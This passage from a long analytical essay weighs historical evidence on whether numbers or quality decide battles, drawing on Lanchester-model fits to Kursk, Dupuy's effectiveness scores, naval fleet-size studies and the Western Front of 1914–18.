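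Dinges, a US Army captain, applied both men's methods to Kursk, for which a similar database covering 15 days had appeared in 1996. The earlier studies had counted every combat unit in the area, but Dinges found that the models fitted considerably better when he counted only the units that were fighting. The table shows his results for those units, with Stymfal's least constrained fit to Iwo Jima for comparison.

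| Battle and method | p | q | n (worth of numbers) | R² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iwo Jima, free exponents | 1.05 | 0.00 | 2.05 | 0.995 |
| Kursk, Bracken's grid search | 1.7 | 0.5 | 2.2 | 0.38 |
| Kursk, regression | 0.57 | 1.69 | −0.12 | 0.55 |
| Kursk, regression with optimised weights | 0.53 | 1.59 | −0.06 | 0.57 |
| Kursk, square law imposed | 1 | 0 | 2 | 0.29 |
| Kursk, linear law imposed | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.62 |
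| Kursk, log law imposed | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.54 |

The Iwo Jima score is not comparable with the others, because Dinges scored his models on daily losses, which is a much harder test.

Estimates of n for the same two weeks of the same battle run from just below zero to 2.2. The linear law has the best score, and its coefficients imply an exchange ratio of about 3.5 to one, which must be in Germany's favour since Soviet losses were far heavier. There are reasons not to rely on this result. The linear law is a special case of a regression with free exponents, so a regression that found the best values would have scored at least as well. Dinges concluded that the standard method, which fits the logarithms of the losses, does not always find the best values. His best fit also came from giving a tank the same weight as one soldier, which is hard to believe for a battle famous for its tanks.

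The log law does nearly as well. When fitted to Kursk, it gives daily losses of 5.2% of strength for one side and 1.3% for the other, regardless of the size of the opposing force. Without reinforcements, the first side, presumably the Soviet, would lose a third of its strength in about eight days and the second in about 32. If armies gave up after losing a fixed share of their troops, quality would decide such a battle almost by itself. But the Red Army had another army group in reserve and committed it. Under the log law, greater numbers help a side mainly by letting it replace its losses.

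*Fitting Lanchester Equations to the Battles of Kursk and Ardennes* (Lucas and Turkes, 2004) explains why the estimates vary so widely. Turkes had earlier tried 39 models on the Kursk data and mapped the error for each pair of exponents. The error barely changes over a wide area around the best pair, so small differences in how an analyst handles the data can move the best fit a long way. Lucas and Turkes concluded that none of the three Lanchester laws fits either battle particularly well, and that all three give about the same result with the right coefficients.

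This is probably because the armies' sizes changed much less over a few weeks than their daily losses, which depended on how hard they fought. The choice of law hardly affects how well the losses of 1943 can be reproduced, but it matters a great deal for 300 aircraft against 950, where the laws predict different winners.

Letting the kill rates change during the battle improves the fit. Lucas and Dinges later got better results for Kursk by dividing it into phases. *Fitting Heterogeneous Lanchester Models on the Kursk Campaign* (2019), which models tank and artillery fire separately, reports greater accuracy when each day is treated as a separate battle. But a model that needs new coefficients every day can only describe a battle afterwards, not predict what a lead in quality will be worth.

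### Many short battles

Comparing separate battles avoids part of this problem, because the force ratio varies much more between battles than within one. Fain's *The Lanchester Equations and Historical Warfare* (1977) analyses 60 engagements in Italy in 1943 and 1944, most of them two or three days long. It partly repeats D. Willard's earlier study of battles from 1618 to 1905.

Under the linear law the exchange ratio does not depend on numbers, and under the square law it improves for the larger side. But Willard and Fain both found that the more a side outnumbered its enemy, the fewer casualties it inflicted for each one it suffered. Fain's estimate makes n, as defined above, about 0.4. The correlation was weak, at −0.26, and she thought that no straight line would fit the points well. When she replaced headcounts with estimates of combat power that accounted for terrain, posture and, where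 the records allowed, morale and leadership, the side with more combat power tended to have the better exchange ratio, though the correlation was still only 0.30.

Fain also sorted the battles by how well the defender had dug in. Defenders in fortified positions caused casualties at almost three times the attackers' rate, but attackers had the advantage against a hasty defence. She tentatively concluded that tactics matter a good deal to the result.

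Christopher Lawrence, who directs the Dupuy Institute, lists nine tests of the Lanchester equations made since 1975 in the institute's *Lanchester equations have been weighed*. In his view, none of them established the square law, and none really established the linear law either. Bracken and Dinges would presumably disagree about the linear law. Lawrence looks right about the square law, at least for land battles, where the one good fit, Iwo Jima, is a weak test. The claim that a force's strength grows with the square of its numbers therefore has little support from land warfare, which weakens arguments for mass that rely on it.

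### Measuring skill by its results

Trevor Dupuy, the American colonel and historian for whom the Dupuy Institute is named, tried to measure quality directly. His combat effectiveness value, 1.63 at Antietam, is the actual power ratio divided by the predicted one. The prediction starts from each side's numbers and weapon scores and adjusts for circumstances such as defensive posture. The actual ratio reflects whether each side carried out its mission, what ground it gained or held, and its casualties.

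Dupuy estimated in *Technology and the Human Factor in War* (1997) that 100 German soldiers at Kursk were worth 240 Soviet soldiers with comparable equipment, a ratio of 2.4. He based this on an armoured corps's eight-day drive towards the town of Oboyan. The German ratio averaged only about 1.2 against the Western Allies in Italy and north-west Europe. He thought the British ratio in the Falklands in 1982 was probably between 2.5 and 4, but the data for that war were poor.

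Weapon scores are a weak basis for analysis. An analyst who attended Dupuy's briefings recalls, in an account on the Dupuy Institute site, that Dupuy knew his scoring method was arbitrary and hoped that applying it consistently would make up for this.

He also calculated what he called a casualty tradeoff. In the Oboyan drive, 100 Germans caused 5.15 Soviet casualties a day and 100 Soviet soldiers caused 1.11 German ones, a tradeoff of 4.6. The tradeoff is the exchange ratio multiplied by the ratio of Soviet to German numbers, so with two Soviet soldiers for each German, an exchange ratio of 2.3 would have produced it. Under the square law, the tradeoff is the right way to compare quality, because extra targets do not bring extra casualties. If losses rise with the number of men exposed, as most of the Kursk fits suggest, it overstates German skill, because some Soviet casualties occurred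 only because there were more Soviet soldiers to hit.

The larger difficulty is that the effectiveness value is a remainder, and Dupuy had to decide what caused it. At Antietam he assumed that Northern and Southern soldiers were equally good, so he attributed the whole 1.63 to generalship, scoring Robert E. Lee at 10 and George McClellan at 6. At Kursk he attributed the 2.4 to the quality of the German forces. The calculation cannot separate the effects of generalship, troop quality, better radios and luck, so these values do not show how much strategic judgment contributes.

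A value calculated from one battle can still be evidence if it recurs in others, and this supports Dupuy's case. He found a consistent German edge over the Western Allies from September 1943 to January 1945. The edge was modest, but it lasted 16 months against opponents who had every reason and opportunity to learn. Germany was losing the war throughout, and Dupuy attributed its defeat to Allied numbers rather than Allied technology.

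Even that small lead depends on how one counts. In one set of battles that the Dupuy Institute analysed, American attackers lost 2.41 men for each German lost, but the figure fell to 1.06 once the institute weighted the engagements. A few small disasters had raised the first figure, including a crossing of the Rapido River in Italy where the ratio was 48 to one. The institute still credits the Germans with an edge of 20 to 30%. In Bracken's equations for the Ardennes, Allied soldiers were more effective than German ones if only combat troops are counted, and equally effective if everybody is.

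### How often the larger force wins

Lanchester's equations predict casualties, but commanders care more about who wins. In the Dupuy Institute's *The World War I Cases from the Division-level Database* and related posts, Lawrence tabulated attackers' success by force ratio for 672 roughly division-sized engagements between 1904 and 1991 and 243 battles between 1600 and 1900. He also tabulated the 49 battles of the American Civil War separately. The table gives the share of attacks that succeeded, with the number of cases in brackets.

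| Attackers per defender | 1904–1991 | 1600–1900 | American Civil War |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 to 1 | 42% (77) | 54% (81) | 18% (11) |
| 1 to 1.5 | 55% (150) | 56% (71) | 36% (14) |
| 1.5 to 2 | 59% (123) | 63% (38) | 25% (12) |
| 2 to 2.5 | 71% (56) | 50% (16) | 50% (6) |
| 2.5 to 3 | 83% (53) | 57% (7) | none |
| 3 to 3.5 | 69% (48) | 100% (5) | 100% (1) |
| 4 to 6 | 65% (66) | 75% (4) | 100% (1) |

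In the modern cases, an attacker's chance of success doubles as the force ratio rises from below one to one to almost three to one, then falls somewhat at higher ratios. The most likely reason is that commanders bring four or five times the enemy's numbers against positions they expect to be hard to take. Some of these attacks were also only probes by a small part of the force. When Lawrence removed 102 limited attacks, the success rate at four to six to one rose from 65% to 73%, still below the rate at two and a half to one.

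In the older battles, outnumbered attackers won more than half the time. Lawrence thinks many of them attacked because they had some other advantage, such as training, morale or position. Generals with neither numbers nor skill usually don't attack, so attacks of that kind rarely appear in the table, which makes numbers look less useful than they are.

The Civil War comes closest to a controlled comparison. Officers on both sides had trained at the same academy, and the armies used mostly the same weapons and doctrine, so they were roughly equal in quality. Outnumbered attackers won only 18% of the time, and attackers generally won more often as their relative numbers increased. The sample is small, but the result fits the view that numbers matter most when neither side has a qualitative advantage.

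Lawrence's best evidence for the effect of a real gap in quality is 73 engagements between German and Soviet forces around Kharkov and Kursk in 1943. When the Germans attacked with about twice the enemy's numbers or more, they succeeded in all 21 cases. Soviet attacks succeeded in five out of nine cases at similar odds, and failed in seven out of ten at roughly even odds or worse. Lawrence concludes that the Germans were two or three times better, unit for unit. That agrees with Dupuy's estimate of 2.4, though the two estimates draw on some of the same battles. By the end of August 1943, the Red Army had won at Kursk and retaken Kharkov.

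### Testing numbers, technology and skill together

Biddle tested whether numbers, technology or force employment best explains military outcomes. He used case studies, statistics and computer simulation, and according to the Ashbrook Center review, force employment did better than the other two explanations in all of them. He wrote that the usual measures of national strength were "no better than coin flips" at predicting military outcomes. The materially weaker side has won about half of modern wars. In battles, he found that several measures of resources did not predict casualty ratios. The density of defending troops did affect how much ground attackers gained, which gives some support to the explanation based on numbers.

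Beckley (2010), in *Economic Development and Military Effectiveness*, objected to both halves of this. His first objection was that when one side is plainly stronger, the other usually gives way without fighting, unless it has some offsetting advantage such as greater resolve. Suppose one side is clearly stronger in each of 100 disputes, and the weaker side concedes in 90 of them. In the other ten it fights, because it has strengths that don't appear in the figures, and it wins five. A researcher who studies only the wars will conclude that strength doesn't predict who wins, although the stronger side prevailed in 95 of the 100 disputes. The same reasoning applies to visible advantages in quality.

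Beckley's second objection is that the battle tests compare casualty ratios, which measure an army's quality per soldier, with measures of a state's total resources. There is no reason to expect big countries to have better soldiers, and they may well settle for lower quality because they can absorb the losses. Beckley repeats a Finnish saying that each Finn is worth ten Russians, which still leaves the Finns with a problem if an eleventh Russian comes.

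Beckley compared countries by wealth per person and found that, across several hundred battles fought from 1898 to 1987, the army with the more developed economy behind it regularly fought better per soldier. Biddle and Long, in *Democracy and Military Effectiveness*, had attributed military effectiveness to education, good relations between soldiers and civilian leaders, and Western culture. When Beckley added economic development to the analysis, education and culture no longer mattered, and democracy seemed to make armies slightly worse. These traits tend to occur in the same rich countries, so it is hard to be sure which one makes armies fight better.

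If Beckley is right, military quality comes largely from economic development, which takes decades. A country could therefore expect a lasting lead over a poorer opponent, but not over a near-peer at a similar level of development. Beckley noted in 2010 that, on this view, China's economic growth was also increasing its military potential.

Biddle's and Beckley's results rest on versions of the same American army database, and Biddle pointed out its defects. After cleaning, it held 381 battles from 18 of the 46 interstate wars of the twentieth century, and 85% of the battles involved the United States, Israel or Germany. The compilers did not list where each number came from, so later researchers cannot check them. Findings from this sample are mostly about three unusually capable armies, two of which often fought much weaker opponents.

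Researchers have since assembled exchange ratios for battles in wars with more than two participants from 1816 to 1990, because casualty totals for a whole war don't show who inflicted them on whom. Victories can have very different exchange ratios. The Soviet Union beat Finland in the Winter War of 1939–40 but lost more than five men for each Finnish loss, while the United States beat Iraq in 1991 with an exchange ratio of more than 30 to one in its favor. Egypt lost about 13 men for every Israeli in their War of Attrition, which ended in a draw.

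In 2012, Ryan Grauer and Michael Horowitz tested Biddle's modern system against the outcomes of decisive battles. But they could identify a decisive battle only by knowing how the war had ended, and a record of wins leaves out the winner's losses. In 1979 China won the fighting around Lang Son in northern Vietnam, but Vietnamese resistance convinced it that going on to Hanoi would bring unacceptable losses. A test that counts this only as a Chinese victory leaves out how the Vietnamese army helped deter an advance on Hanoi.

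Mackubin Owens's review for the Ashbrook Center raises a simpler objection to Biddle, which applies to most of the evidence on skill. Military historians broadly agree that the German army was better than its opponents at fighting battles and campaigns in both world wars, yet Germany lost both. Owens attributes this to Allied material superiority and bad German strategic choices. Biddle's tests cover battles and operations, so even if they are right about force employment, they don't show who wins a long war.

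### Fleets

The record at sea looks much more favourable to numbers. Tangredi (2023), in *Bigger Fleets Win*, examined 28 wars in which naval combat played a substantial part. The larger fleet won 25, and a smaller fleet with better technology won the other three. The cases go back to the Greek wars against Persia around 500 BC, according to Lendon (2023) in *Expert's warning to US Navy on China*. Tangredi, a retired US Navy captain at the Naval War College, was arguing against the belief that numbers no longer matter. Some estimates have China's navy reaching 460 ships by the end of the decade while the American fleet falls to perhaps 260.

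Tangredi chose wars in which, in the judgment of reputable historians, naval operations contributed significantly to the result, and he defined victory as achieving the aims of the war. He also writes that when fleets were roughly equal in size, better strategy and better-trained crews decided the war, but he gives no separate number for those cases in his text. Some of the 25 victories he counts may therefore have been due to skill.

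Size and quality also tend to go together. A state that can afford a large navy can usually afford to train it, and Tangredi concedes that operating a large fleet leads to more extensive training. Britain's navy in the Napoleonic wars had more ships, better crews and, in Nelson, a better admiral, though the French built better ships. Tangredi argues that numbers were decisive because they let Britain concentrate or disperse its fleet as needed. This is plausible, but he cannot show it with 28 cases and no statistical controls.

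The three exceptions, each lasting at least 60 years, count against his claim that technological advantages were "inevitably short-lived". Byzantium held off larger numbers of Arabs, Vikings and others until about the year 1000, when the Arabs acquired an equivalent of its incendiary weapon, Greek fire. The Portuguese kept their advantage in the Indian Ocean from 1500 to 1580, and Europeans kept theirs against China from about 1840 to 1900. But none of these is clearly a contest between near-peers. Tangredi says that between equally competent opponents with similar technology, the larger fleet always won unless the other was extraordinarily lucky.

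Numbers might count for more at sea than on land because ships cannot dig in or hide behind a ridge. The cover and dispersal that protect a skilled army are harder to achieve, so more of the fighting comes down to finding and hitting the enemy. Tangredi even says that attrition is the sole goal of naval warfare. The aimed-fire laws that fit land battles so badly might therefore fit naval battles better, but nobody has daily data from a long naval campaign to compare with the data from Kursk.

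Tangredi quotes a 2017 judgment by the Dupuy Institute that the previous 25 years had provided no examples of combat between conventional forces with similar levels of advanced technology and competence. The best-documented modern naval war between near-peers is still the Pacific War. Japan began it with superior torpedoes and the Zero fighter, but the United States soon countered these or produced equivalents. Each side started with eight aircraft carriers. During the war, Japan built 18 carriers of all types and the United States built 144, by Tangredi's count. He credits the victory to American industry and the size of the American fleet, but most of that fleet did not exist when the war began, so the case is better evidence for the value of production than for the value of starting with more ships.

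## The Western Front, 1914–18: new weapons and methods in a long stalemate

The Western Front of the First World War can show how an opponent responds to an advantage over several years, which tables of separate battles can't. Near-peers faced each other along almost the same line for four years, and historians know roughly when each new weapon appeared and when the enemy countered it. Showalter (2014), in *On the Road to Modern War*, writes that like had not confronted like to such a degree since the middle of the eighteenth century. He calls the result a war of nuances, in which each side looked for small advantages that might somehow become decisive.

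### Breaking in without breaking through

Attacks could succeed despite machine guns. On 1 July 1916, the first day of the Battle of the Somme, the French Sixth Army took all its objectives and lost 1,590 men. The British beside it lost 57,000, nearly 20,000 of them killed, largely because their commanders had spread the artillery too thinly over objectives that were too deep. 1914-1918-Online's *Warfare 1914-1918* compares the two attacks and describes how quickly the British improved. They captured the second German position on 14 July, but then took two months to get past a wood just beyond it.

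An attacker with enough guns could usually take the enemy's front line, and often the second. But according to David Stevenson's *Joint or All-Arms Warfare on the Western Front, 1918*, neither side advanced more than about six miles between autumn 1914 and autumn 1917, apart from ground the Germans gave up voluntarily.

The front ran about 450 miles from the Belgian coast to Switzerland, and millions of men held it, so there was no open flank. Attackers had to advance straight at the enemy, whose field guns could each fire up to 20 shells a minute. Artillery caused about 60% of deaths on the Western Front. Attackers therefore shelled the defenders first, often for days, to destroy their machine guns and barbed wire. According to *The Dynamics of Doctrine* (Lupfer, 1981), a US Army study of German tactics, the British fired 1,628,000 shells at the start of the Somme, including those fired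 in the six days of preparation.

Shelling before an attack got infantry into the enemy's front trenches, but it also gave away where the attack was coming and cratered the ground they had to cross. Once the infantry were in the trenches, their guns were firing at the limit of their range, and horses had to drag the guns forward through the mud. Telephone wires stopped at the old front line. Beyond it, commanders relied on messengers, who could take hours if they got through at all, so generals often didn't know where their men had succeeded and gunners didn't know what to fire at.

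Meanwhile the defender's telephones still worked, and railways behind his front brought up fresh divisions. The 1914-1918-online article on military developments describes the problem as slow movement on the battlefield against fast movement behind it. *No Man’s Land, Part II*, by the historian Bret Devereaux on ACOUP, calls it a race between men on foot and trains, which the trains always won. Heavier shelling made the first line easier to take but slowed the attacker's reinforcements, because it tore up the ground they had to cross.

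In the winter of 1916–17 the Germans made attacking harder by adopting what Lupfer calls an elastic defence-in-depth. They kept few men in the front line, where Allied shells fell most heavily, and held counter-attack units further back. By 1917 a German position might have five successive defensive systems. These methods worked well against the French in April 1917 and the British that August.

### Gas, fighters and tanks

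The Germans released chlorine from canisters at Ypres on 22 April 1915, and the Allied line north of the town collapsed, but the effect was local. Germany was the only user of gas for about two months, until the French fired gas shells that June. The British released their own chlorine at Loos in September, five months after Ypres. Reasonably efficient masks also appeared quickly. By 1918 both sides were firing gas mainly in shells, above all to silence enemy guns, and it had become an ordinary part of a bombardment. Germany's only disadvantage late in the war was a rubber shortage, which made its masks worse.

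In the air, Germany's lead came from a gear that timed a machine gun to fire between the blades of a spinning propeller, so a pilot could aim by pointing the whole aircraft. Fokker monoplanes with this gear reached the front in summer 1915, and the British later called the following months the "Fokker scourge". The Allies first responded with aircraft that did not need the gear. The French mounted a gun on the upper wing to fire over the propeller, and the British built fighters with the propeller behind the pilot. These aircraft ended the German lead in the first half of 1916, after perhaps six to nine months, and Allied synchronised guns followed that year.

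In autumn 1916 Germany regained the lead in the air with the Albatros, a fighter with two synchronised guns, and lost it again during 1917. Showalter says that improved aircraft reached the front in six-month cycles, and that the dominant fighter of spring 1917 was "a flying target" a year later.

A different German advantage in the air lasted much longer. The article on military developments in 1914-1918-online reports that the Germans consistently shot down two to three Allied aircraft for each one they lost, while outnumbered about two to one. Better training probably explains some of this, since training accidents caused a quarter of German pilot losses but nearly half of British ones. The Germans also fought mostly over their own side of the lines, where a pilot who landed safely could fly again. But Germany built 47,637 aircraft and the Allies 138,685, or 2.9 times as many. Relative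 to production, shooting down two to three aircraft for each loss was about break-even at best. That comparison is rough, because many aircraft crashed or wore out without meeting an enemy.

The Allied lead in tanks lasted until the end of the war because Germany made little effort to build its own. The British built 2,636 tanks and the French 3,900, while the Germans fielded 15 of their own and 75 captured ones. Ludendorff, who directed German operations from 1916, thought scarce industrial capacity would be better used for lorries.

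The lead mattered less than one would expect from these numbers. Of the 49 British tanks that attacked on the Somme on 15 September 1916, only three were working the next day, and most of the others had broken down. The Germans trained gunners to fire directly at tanks, built obstacles, and introduced a 13 mm rifle that could pierce armour. At Cambrai in November 1917 the British surprised the Germans with 476 tanks and broke into their defences, but ten days later a German counter-attack took back much of the ground.

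Even in August 1918, at Amiens, the British had 414 tanks available on the first day, 145 on the second, 85 on the third, 38 on the fourth and six on the fifth. The historian John Terraine argued that the later numbers mattered more than the first, since an attack had to keep going to break through. The tanks of 1918 were also too slow to outpace reinforcements arriving by train. The British Mark V moved at about five miles an hour and had a range of 45 miles. The German Panzer II of the next war could reach 24.5 miles an hour.

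### How both sides arrived at the modern system

The most important advantage of the war was a way of fighting that both sides helped develop, which Biddle calls the modern system. Armies that use it combine small-unit tactics with defense in depth, hold back reserves, and concentrate forces at chosen points while accepting risk elsewhere.

The attacking methods go back at least to 1915. After leading an assault that May, the French captain André Laffargue wrote a pamphlet proposing a sudden bombardment through the full depth of the enemy position. Trained infantry would then push past strongpoints, leaving them to later waves. The Germans captured a copy in summer 1916, translated it at once and issued it to their units. By then, Captain Wilhelm Rohr had been training a German assault detachment in similar methods for about a year.

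Historians disagree about who deserves credit for infiltration tactics. The survey of warfare in 1914-1918-Online says that the French tested them in 1915 and that writers often wrongly attribute them to the Germans. Lupfer accepts that many of the ideas were French but thinks the Germans put more of them into practice. Laffargue's proposals never became French doctrine. According to Devereaux, French attacks using similar methods made big advances in 1915, but counter-attacks nearly always took back the ground.

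German units changed how they fought. A storm battalion attacked in three waves. The first found the enemy's positions, the second followed about 250 metres behind and pushed through the weak points, and the third brought up heavier weapons about 150 metres behind the second. Ordinary infantry then dealt with the defenders the three waves had bypassed.

Colonel Georg Bruchmüller, who refined his artillery methods against the Russians, replaced days of shelling with a few hours of very intense fire. His guns hit headquarters and telephone links, then enemy batteries, then infantry positions. He aimed to stun the defenders until German infantry could reach them, rather than to destroy the defences.

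A short bombardment is a surprise only if the guns don't fire practice shots at their targets first. Captain Erich Pulkowski's method was to test each gun behind the lines and record how its shells departed from the standard tables. On the day of an attack, gunners corrected for that error and for wind, air pressure and powder temperature, and worked out their aim from a map. He taught this to about 6,000 officers and sergeants before March 1918. The British had used the same idea at Cambrai several months earlier, but technical errors made the results uneven.

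The Germans combined these methods on a large scale at Riga in September 1917 and at Caporetto in Italy that October. They also used storm-troop tactics in the west at Cambrai on 30 November.

Defence in depth spread slowly from the Germans to the Allies. The British adopted a version in the winter of 1917–18, a year after the Germans, but Lupfer found that they had not properly reorganised or retrained their army for it, and had not understood its essential ideas. General Pétain ordered the same change in the French army, but the commander of the Sixth Army refused to carry it out because he would not give up ground. An army could copy gas weapons within months, but it had to train hundreds of thousands of men and persuade their generals before a new method worked.

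### Operation Michael

As Russia left the war, Germany moved troops west, and its divisions there rose from 150 in October 1917 to 192 in March 1918. The United States had declared war in April 1917, and the Germans expected that it would take about a year to have a decisive influence. They therefore had one chance to win before American troops arrived in large numbers.

According to Mental Floss' *Avenging Angel*, a popular account, 67 divisions took part in Operation Michael, the first of five German offensives. Across the whole front, Germany could fully equip and train only 56 divisions for attack. Early on 21 March, nearly 6,000 guns fired for five hours at the British east of Amiens, and the infantry then advanced through fog. The Germans took about 140 square miles in 24 hours. At the Somme in 1916, the Allies had taken 98 square miles in 140 days and suffered more than half a million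 casualties.

By Lupfer's figures, the two sides' losses on the first day were about equal, at 39,000 to 40,000 Germans and 38,500 British. More Germans than British died, 10,851 to 7,512, but the Germans captured 21,000 men and lost only 300 as prisoners. Counting only the dead and the captured, who could not return to the fighting, the exchange ratio was about 2.6 to one in Germany's favour. By the time the operation ended on 5 April, the Germans had advanced up to 40 miles and taken roughly 1,200 square miles. The usual estimates for the whole battle are about 255,000 Allied and 240,000 German casualties, a ratio only slightly better than even for Germany.

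The German advance in spring 1918 outran its supplies. The army still moved its guns and shells largely by horse, but it had too few horses and about a tenth as many lorries as the Allies. The leading divisions attacked without relief until they were exhausted, hungry soldiers stopped to loot British stores, and some units waited for orders instead of pushing on. The French sent reinforcements by road faster than the Germans expected. General Hermann von Kuhl thought the offensive would have succeeded with 600 tanks. The British general Hubert Essame later questioned this, asking why the Germans had got so much further without tanks in the spring than the Allies did with them afterwards.

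Some historians put more of the blame on German strategic judgment. Paier, in *The German Offensives, 1918*, attributes the failure to the broken ground and the lack of an operational goal once the line had given way. David Zabecki, in *The German 1918 Offensives*, argues that the first two offensives failed because the Germans did not exploit the weaknesses of the British army's rail system. They came close to the vital junctions at Amiens and Hazebrouck but took neither.

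Zabecki's explanation is plausible for those two attacks. A force that can't outrun the enemy's trains may still be able to cut the line they use, if it is close enough. But the Germans would have had to reach and hold the junctions with tired men and little artillery, against French troops arriving by lorry. Zabecki attributes the failure of the last three offensives to weaknesses in Germany's railways, which better judgment could have done less to overcome.

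The later attacks achieved less as the Allies learned. Paier thinks the British were already getting used to the German tactics by the second offensive, on 9 April. The Germans advanced twelve miles in a day on 27 May, but they were attacking the French Sixth Army, whose commander had packed his men into the forward trenches. When the Germans attacked again on 9 June, the French had advance warning, absorbed the attack with a flexible defence and counter-attacked. The German tactical lead on the Western Front therefore lasted between three and eleven weeks from the start of Michael, depending on the opponent, although the Allies had seen the method at Riga six months before Michael. Germany suffered about a million casualties in the five offensives, many of them in the attack divisions.

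Biddle uses Operation Michael to test his theory, and the Ashbrook Center review calls the offensive an unprecedented breakthrough. Devereaux calls it a shove, because the Germans never reached open, undefended ground. The disagreement is partly over the word "breakthrough", but if Michael was one, then better force employment can defeat a near-peer's front and still not win the war.

### The Hundred Days

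The Allies counter-attacked on the Marne on 18 July and at Amiens on 8 August, and kept advancing until the armistice on 11 November, gaining up to 100 miles. Ferdinand Foch, the French general commanding the Allied armies, ordered many limited attacks in different places. His armies generally halted each one as it lost momentum and soon struck somewhere else. Ludendorff, by contrast, had meant each of his five offensives to be decisive, and when one failed he tried again elsewhere.

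Foch's better strategic judgment depended on having more equipment. Stevenson explains that the Germans had to move one central force of heavy artillery from sector to sector, whereas the Allies had enough guns to start several attacks in quick succession or sustain them at the same time. The British fired 750,000 shells over three days for the 29 September assault on the Hindenburg Line, Germany's strongest position.

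Allied methods had improved as well. British and French infantry advanced in small groups behind accurate barrages, while aircraft located the enemy's guns. Showalter credits the British with the first modern team of infantry, artillery, tanks and aircraft. But he thinks the tactics and technology of 1918 could not breach even improvised defences without unacceptable losses, though they could keep up a steady pressure that forced the Germans back.

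American personnel in France rose from 220,000 in March 1918 to more than two million in November, while the German army shrank from 5.1 million men to 4.2 million. The Americans were inexperienced, and General Pershing's faith in the rifle and bayonet caused them heavy losses, but they gave the Allies reserves that Germany could no longer match.

The German army was also wearing out. By British estimates, 359,000 German soldiers surrendered in the west during 1918, and Stevenson says even more deserted behind the lines or did not return from leave. At the armistice, Germany had only two fresh divisions in reserve behind the Western Front. According to Roads to the Great War (2024), a history blog that reviews Stevenson's book on 1918, he concluded that Ludendorff lost his nerve as Foch's offensives converged and Germany's ally Bulgaria collapsed.

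German exhaustion probably best explains why the defeat came in 1918. The Allies had already outnumbered the Germans in the west in 1916 and 1917, and they had effective methods for limited attacks by late 1917, yet the line held. In 1918, however, the Germans lost their best assault troops and had to defend large bulges in the line that they had not had time to fortify. Allied numbers and methods turned that weakness into defeat. Stevenson judges that the German army stayed superior "unit for unit" almost to the end, which makes the outcome hard to explain by better Allied fighting alone.

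### The dispute over losses

Several historians believe that the Germans also had the better exchange ratio in the west for most of the war. Winston Churchill argued this in the 1920s in *The World Crisis*, using figures from official German and French records. He calculated that the French usually suffered one and a half to two casualties for each one they inflicted on the Germans, whichever side was attacking. James Edmonds, the British official historian, replied that the German figures left out many of the lightly wounded, whom the British counted.

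Which side suffered fewer casualties at the Somme depends on the estimate of German losses. British official historians put German casualties at 660,000 to 680,000 and Allied casualties at just under 630,000, but other estimates of German casualties are below 500,000. The Allies could therefore have suffered anywhere from about 0.9 to more than 1.25 casualties for each German one.

James McRandle and James Quirk re-examined German losses in *The Blood Test Revisited* (2006), using the German army's medical report from the 1930s. They counted 729,000 German casualties on the Western Front in the second half of 1916, against Churchill's 631,000, but still concluded that the Allies had lost more. They also thought that attrition was eroding the Germans' ability to inflict lopsided losses. In a forum post, *Using German Medical Data to Track Violence on the Western Front*, Todorov objects that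 they ignored much of the report, including how many soldiers died of their wounds. He adds that the report does not contain the monthly reports of killed and missing.

Even the estimate of German war dead has risen by about a quarter since 1918. 1914-1918-Online's *War Losses (Germany)* gives a cumulative total of 1,621,035 for 1918, an adjusted total of 1,900,876 as of 1933, and a recent best estimate of 2,037,000. According to 1914-1918-Online's *War Losses* (2014), most loss figures come from the armies themselves, so their exact origin matters.

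Germany mobilised about 13 million men in the war, and France and the British Empire about 17 million. Another two million Americans reached France. To outlast them, Germany needed an exchange ratio of about 1.5, without counting the men it had to send against Russia. If Churchill was roughly right, its actual ratio was probably near that level at best, and it was well below that in Michael, where losses were even. This is only a rough check, because both sides used many of these men elsewhere or away from the fighting, but it fits with Germany holding on for four years and losing despite its better exchange ratio.

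### The same methods in the east

German methods achieved more against weaker opponents, as would be expected if the western stalemate came from the two sides' similar quality. At Gorlice–Tarnów in May 1915, a short, intense bombardment broke the Russian Third Army's defences, and the attack destroyed that army and forced a general Russian retreat. At Riga in September 1917, the new infantry and artillery tactics succeeded on a large scale. At Caporetto, the Germans and Austrians inflicted 305,000 losses on the Italians, including 275,000 prisoners.

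The results of Russia's attacks also depended on the opponent. In June 1916 General Brusilov won a major victory over the Austro-Hungarian army, but the campaign became a battle of attrition once German reinforcements arrived. Biddle (2022) argues in *Ukraine and the Future of Offensive Maneuver* that this pattern has recurred ever since. In his account, when both sides can handle the complexity of modern war, they usually fight a slow war of attrition, and a clean breakthrough requires a defender who lacks depth, reserves or the will to fight.

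The larger German gains in the east have other explanations, though. Armies there were spread over far more space, Russian defences were less developed, and Russia had few railways with which to bring up reserves. By the time of Riga, revolution had overthrown the tsar and the Russian army was falling apart. Caporetto comes closer to a fair test because French and British divisions could reach Italy. The Italian front stabilised on the River Piave, with Italy still in the war. Differences in skill seem to explain part of the larger German gains, and transport and space seem to explain much of the rest.

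German superiority also took years to decide the war in the east. Russia had more men than Germany but much less industry, so it was a near-peer in manpower at most. It fought on for two and a half years after Gorlice–Tarnów and left the war only after two revolutions. The peace it signed in March 1918 freed German divisions for the attack in France, but Germany still kept about a million men in the east to hold what it had won.

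## Quick victories by better forces: 1940, 1967, 1982 and 1991

German tanks took Amiens and reached the Channel on 20 May 1940, ten days after crossing the frontier. In March 1918 the German army had fought towards Amiens for two weeks and stopped short of it. Israel defeated Egypt, Jordan and Syria in six days in 1967 and wrecked Syria's air defences in Lebanon in an afternoon in 1982. An American-led coalition defeated Iraq in 1991 after about 100 hours of ground fighting. People who think a better force wins outright usually cite these cases, but only France was clearly a near-peer of the country that beat it.

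### France, 1940

Germany attacked on 10 May 1940 with 136 divisions, about as many as the French, British, Belgian and Dutch armies combined. Weapons and Warfare, an unsigned military history site, counts 2,600 German tanks and almost 450 British ones, including 75 Matildas whose armour German anti-tank guns could hardly penetrate. France had roughly another 3,000. The historian Adam Tooze says in an interview, *Germany's new form of war*, that the Germans had only a bare superiority in the air, which they got by risking their whole air force in the opening assault. May (2000) argues in *Strange victory* that the German forces were measurably inferior, and that Germany's top military leaders all saw the attack as a long-odds gamble.

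The Germans used their forces better than the French did, though their plan was a larger advantage. They put all their tanks into ten panzer divisions, each with its own infantry, artillery and engineers, while the French spread many of theirs in small groups among the infantry.

The first version of the German plan, from October 1939, put the main attack in Belgium, much as in 1914. General Erich von Manstein proposed moving it south, and Hitler agreed in February 1940. One army group would attack the Netherlands and northern Belgium and draw the best Allied troops towards it. Meanwhile, seven of the ten panzer divisions would drive through the Ardennes, a hilly forest in southern Belgium and Luxembourg, cross the River Meuse around Sedan, and race to the sea behind the Allied armies.

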